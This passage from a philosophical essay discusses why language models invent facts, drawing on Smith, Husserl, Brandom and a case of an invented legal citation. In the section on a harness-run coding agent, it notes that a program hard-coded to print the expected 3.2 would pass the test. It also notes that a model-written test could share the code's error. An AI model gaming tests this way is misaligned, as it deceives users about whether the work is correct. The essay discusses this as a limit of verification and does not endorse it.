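The evidence for these predictions is incomplete. Retrieval has the most support, since Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which it reduced invention. They add that it doesn't remove the reward for guessing when a search finds nothing. Retrieval alone also doesn't make a system reliable. In *Denotation Without Answerability*, anotherpanacea reports that a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues still found substantial rates of invention in leading AI tools for legal research. For images, Reynolds cites a 2023 study in which models that could process pictures described objects that weren't in the pictures.

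Checking can help a model with one task and not another. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spells the word letter by letter and reliably gets the right answer, 1. Spelling works here because the question contains everything the model needs. It would not help the model find Kalai's birthday. The comparison is imperfect because the two models also differ in their training.

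None of this tests Reynolds's main prediction, that different aids help with different tasks. He proposes giving a model retrieval, a measuring tool or both, and asking it two sets of medical questions, one answerable from published guidelines and the other requiring a current measurement of a patient. He predicts that retrieval will help mainly with the first set and the measuring tool with the second. If retrieval alone helped equally with both, that would count against this prediction. So far he has tried his method of analysis only on simulated data, which cannot show how real systems behave.

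Even a successful result would have a simpler explanation, that models do better when they have the information a question requires. Reynolds admits that this explanation predicts the same pattern. His theory differs from it more clearly when two arrangements have the same information but different checkers. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are false, and two checkers each misjudge 100 answers. The first was trained in much the same way as the model and tends to miss the same errors, so it passes 80 of the false answers and wrongly rejects 20 true ones. The second passes only 20 false answers but wrongly rejects 80 true ones. Both are 90 per cent accurate, but the second catches four times as many errors. Whether it is the better checker also depends on how much harm it does to reject true answers.

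### Reckoning and judgement

Some philosophers think a model would lack something important even with every aid in the table. Brian Cantwell Smith, in *Reckoning and Judgment*, distinguishes two kinds of intelligence. *Reckoning* is the calculating kind, at which computers excel, and it includes what neural networks do. *Judgment* is deliberate thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action. In passages from his 2019 book quoted in Drossbucket's *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022), he adds that a system with judgment knows the difference between appearance and reality, and *defers* to objects. When its representation and the world disagree, it treats the representation as mistaken. This is close to Haugeland's demand that a chemist hold herself to the flask.

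In Smith's example, someone tells a computer to copy a file to a USB stick. Just before it does so, a trickster swaps the stick for another. The computer copies the file to the wrong stick, and in Smith's view it cannot distinguish a particular stick from *whatever is in the drive*.

A person can be fooled in the same way. The woman at her desk did not notice when a cleaner replaced her broken cup with an identical one. But if someone told her, she would understand that this was not the cup she had meant. A programmer could have the computer record the stick's serial number and stop if the number changed. Smith could say that *the stick with this number* is just another description, and that a cleverer trickster could swap in another stick that fits it. But people too rely on marks and histories to recognise things again, so it is not obvious what the computer would still be missing. Drossbucket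 finds it hard to tell how far judgement is a specific mechanism and how far it is a sketch of a future theory. That uncertainty makes it hard to say what would count as evidence that a machine had judgement.

### Is the output an empty intention?

In *Language, maths, and code extend the human mind out into the world*, Ken Archer, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and the phenomenologist Harald Wiltsche start from Husserl. They describe someone walking round a car, who at first simply sees one thing from changing angles. When she notices a scratch, she stops and sees the car as red, smooth and damaged. Words can now express this structure, but it was already there in what she saw. According to Microsoft's *Extending Human Intelligence Through AI*, which summarises their research, language models learn from the words people have used to express such structures. Experience keeps correcting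 people's beliefs, whereas a model extends patterns within text, and this is why it invents things.

The idea that language connects human and artificial intelligence goes back to Sokolowski's *Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (1988). He distinguished two senses of "artificial", since artificial flowers only look like flowers but artificial light really is light. He thought that artificial intelligence is more like artificial light if it transforms writing. Writing already lets thought work in the thinker's absence. Travellers can learn from a neon "Hotel" sign that they can get a room, though the person who put it up may be miles away.

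A language model's output resembles one of Husserl's empty intentions, such as a morning thought about that evening's sunset, in that both present something that is not there to be seen. Most human thoughts are empty in this sense, including many true ones, so emptiness cannot be what is wrong with the output. But an empty intention also belongs to someone who can later recognise the sunset as the one she meant. When a model working alone prints that the sunset will be orange, only a reader can watch the sky and find that it is. The output is therefore more like the hotel sign, because it gives the reader words for an empty intention of her own, which the sunset may then fulfil or disappoint.

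### A program that fails its test

Both diagnoses fit a model that only produces text better than one that can act on the results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers turn a model into an agent by adding a *harness*, a program that repeatedly calls the model, runs its tools and returns the results to it.

Suppose a user wants a program that averages three lead readings, 2.9, 3.1 and 3.6 mg, and supplies a test that passes only if the result is 3.2. The model writes a program that adds the readings and divides by two. The harness runs it, gets 4.8 and adds a failure message to the text the model is processing. The model changes the two to a three, and the program passes. This arrangement meets all five of Reynolds's conditions. If the model had also written the test, it might have made the same mistake in both, and the third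 condition would have failed.

The control extends only to what the test covers. A program that always printed 3.2 would also pass, though it would fail a second test whose readings had a different average. If the instrument was badly calibrated, a correct average of its readings would still misstate the amount of lead.

The model defers at least in its behaviour, because it revises its draft in response to the result. Smith could reply that it defers to the test and not to what the test is for. That criticism is fair if the model settles for printing 3.2, but weaker if it rejects this shortcut and asks when the instrument was last calibrated. Smith could still deny that the model has judgement, since he also requires a commitment to its own existence and to the world. If that is required, revising a program could not settle whether the model has judgement.

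The Husserlian account has more trouble with this case. The first run looks like a disappointment and the second like a fulfilment, and Husserl allowed that working out a number can fulfil a thought. The failure message is text, but its wording depended on what happened when a computer ran the program, so the model is no longer just extending patterns in what people have written. Wiltsche and Archer can say that nobody experienced the failure, but then an error can be found and repaired without anyone experiencing it.

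### Caesar and the missing case

People also make claims that they cannot check by looking. A historian who writes that Caesar crossed the Rubicon in 49 BC cannot observe the crossing, but her claim can still be corrected if someone finds an inscription or notices that two sources copied a third. She can read about the discovery and revise her book. A model with access to new publications could revise its answer too, so the ability to revise a claim in response to new evidence does not distinguish people from models.

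Mandelkern and Linzen's story of Izzy, which Reynolds retells, illustrates the difference between having access to the facts and being committed to a claim. Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory-deprivation chamber and knows the world only through a text screen, so he has fewer ways to check a claim about lead than a model connected to an assay. But if he asserts something and later learns that it was false, he is still the person who said it, and he ought to withdraw it and reconsider whatever he inferred from it. In Brandom's terms, the claim stays on his score until he withdraws it. A chatbot may start its next conversation with no trace of what it printed in the last. Stored memory can narrow this difference, since a system with a record of its statements could go back and correct them.

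It is harder to say who is responsible for a false statement. anotherpanacea discusses a lawyer called Lee, whose brief cited *Matter of Bourguignon*, a case that a language model had invented. Lee was at fault because she had not found and read the opinion, as her profession required. She did not need to have witnessed the case, since lawyers rarely witness the cases they cite. Unlike Lee, the model had no duty to read the opinion and no licence to lose.

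Sokolowski could point to the person who put up the hotel sign and who can be held responsible for what it says. Nobody chose the words of the invented citation in that way. In the summary on Microsoft's site, Archer and Wiltsche conclude that the people who build AI systems are responsible and cannot pass that responsibility to the models. Lee's case suggests that users share it, because although the builders could have connected the model to a database of cases, only Lee could decide whether to file the brief.
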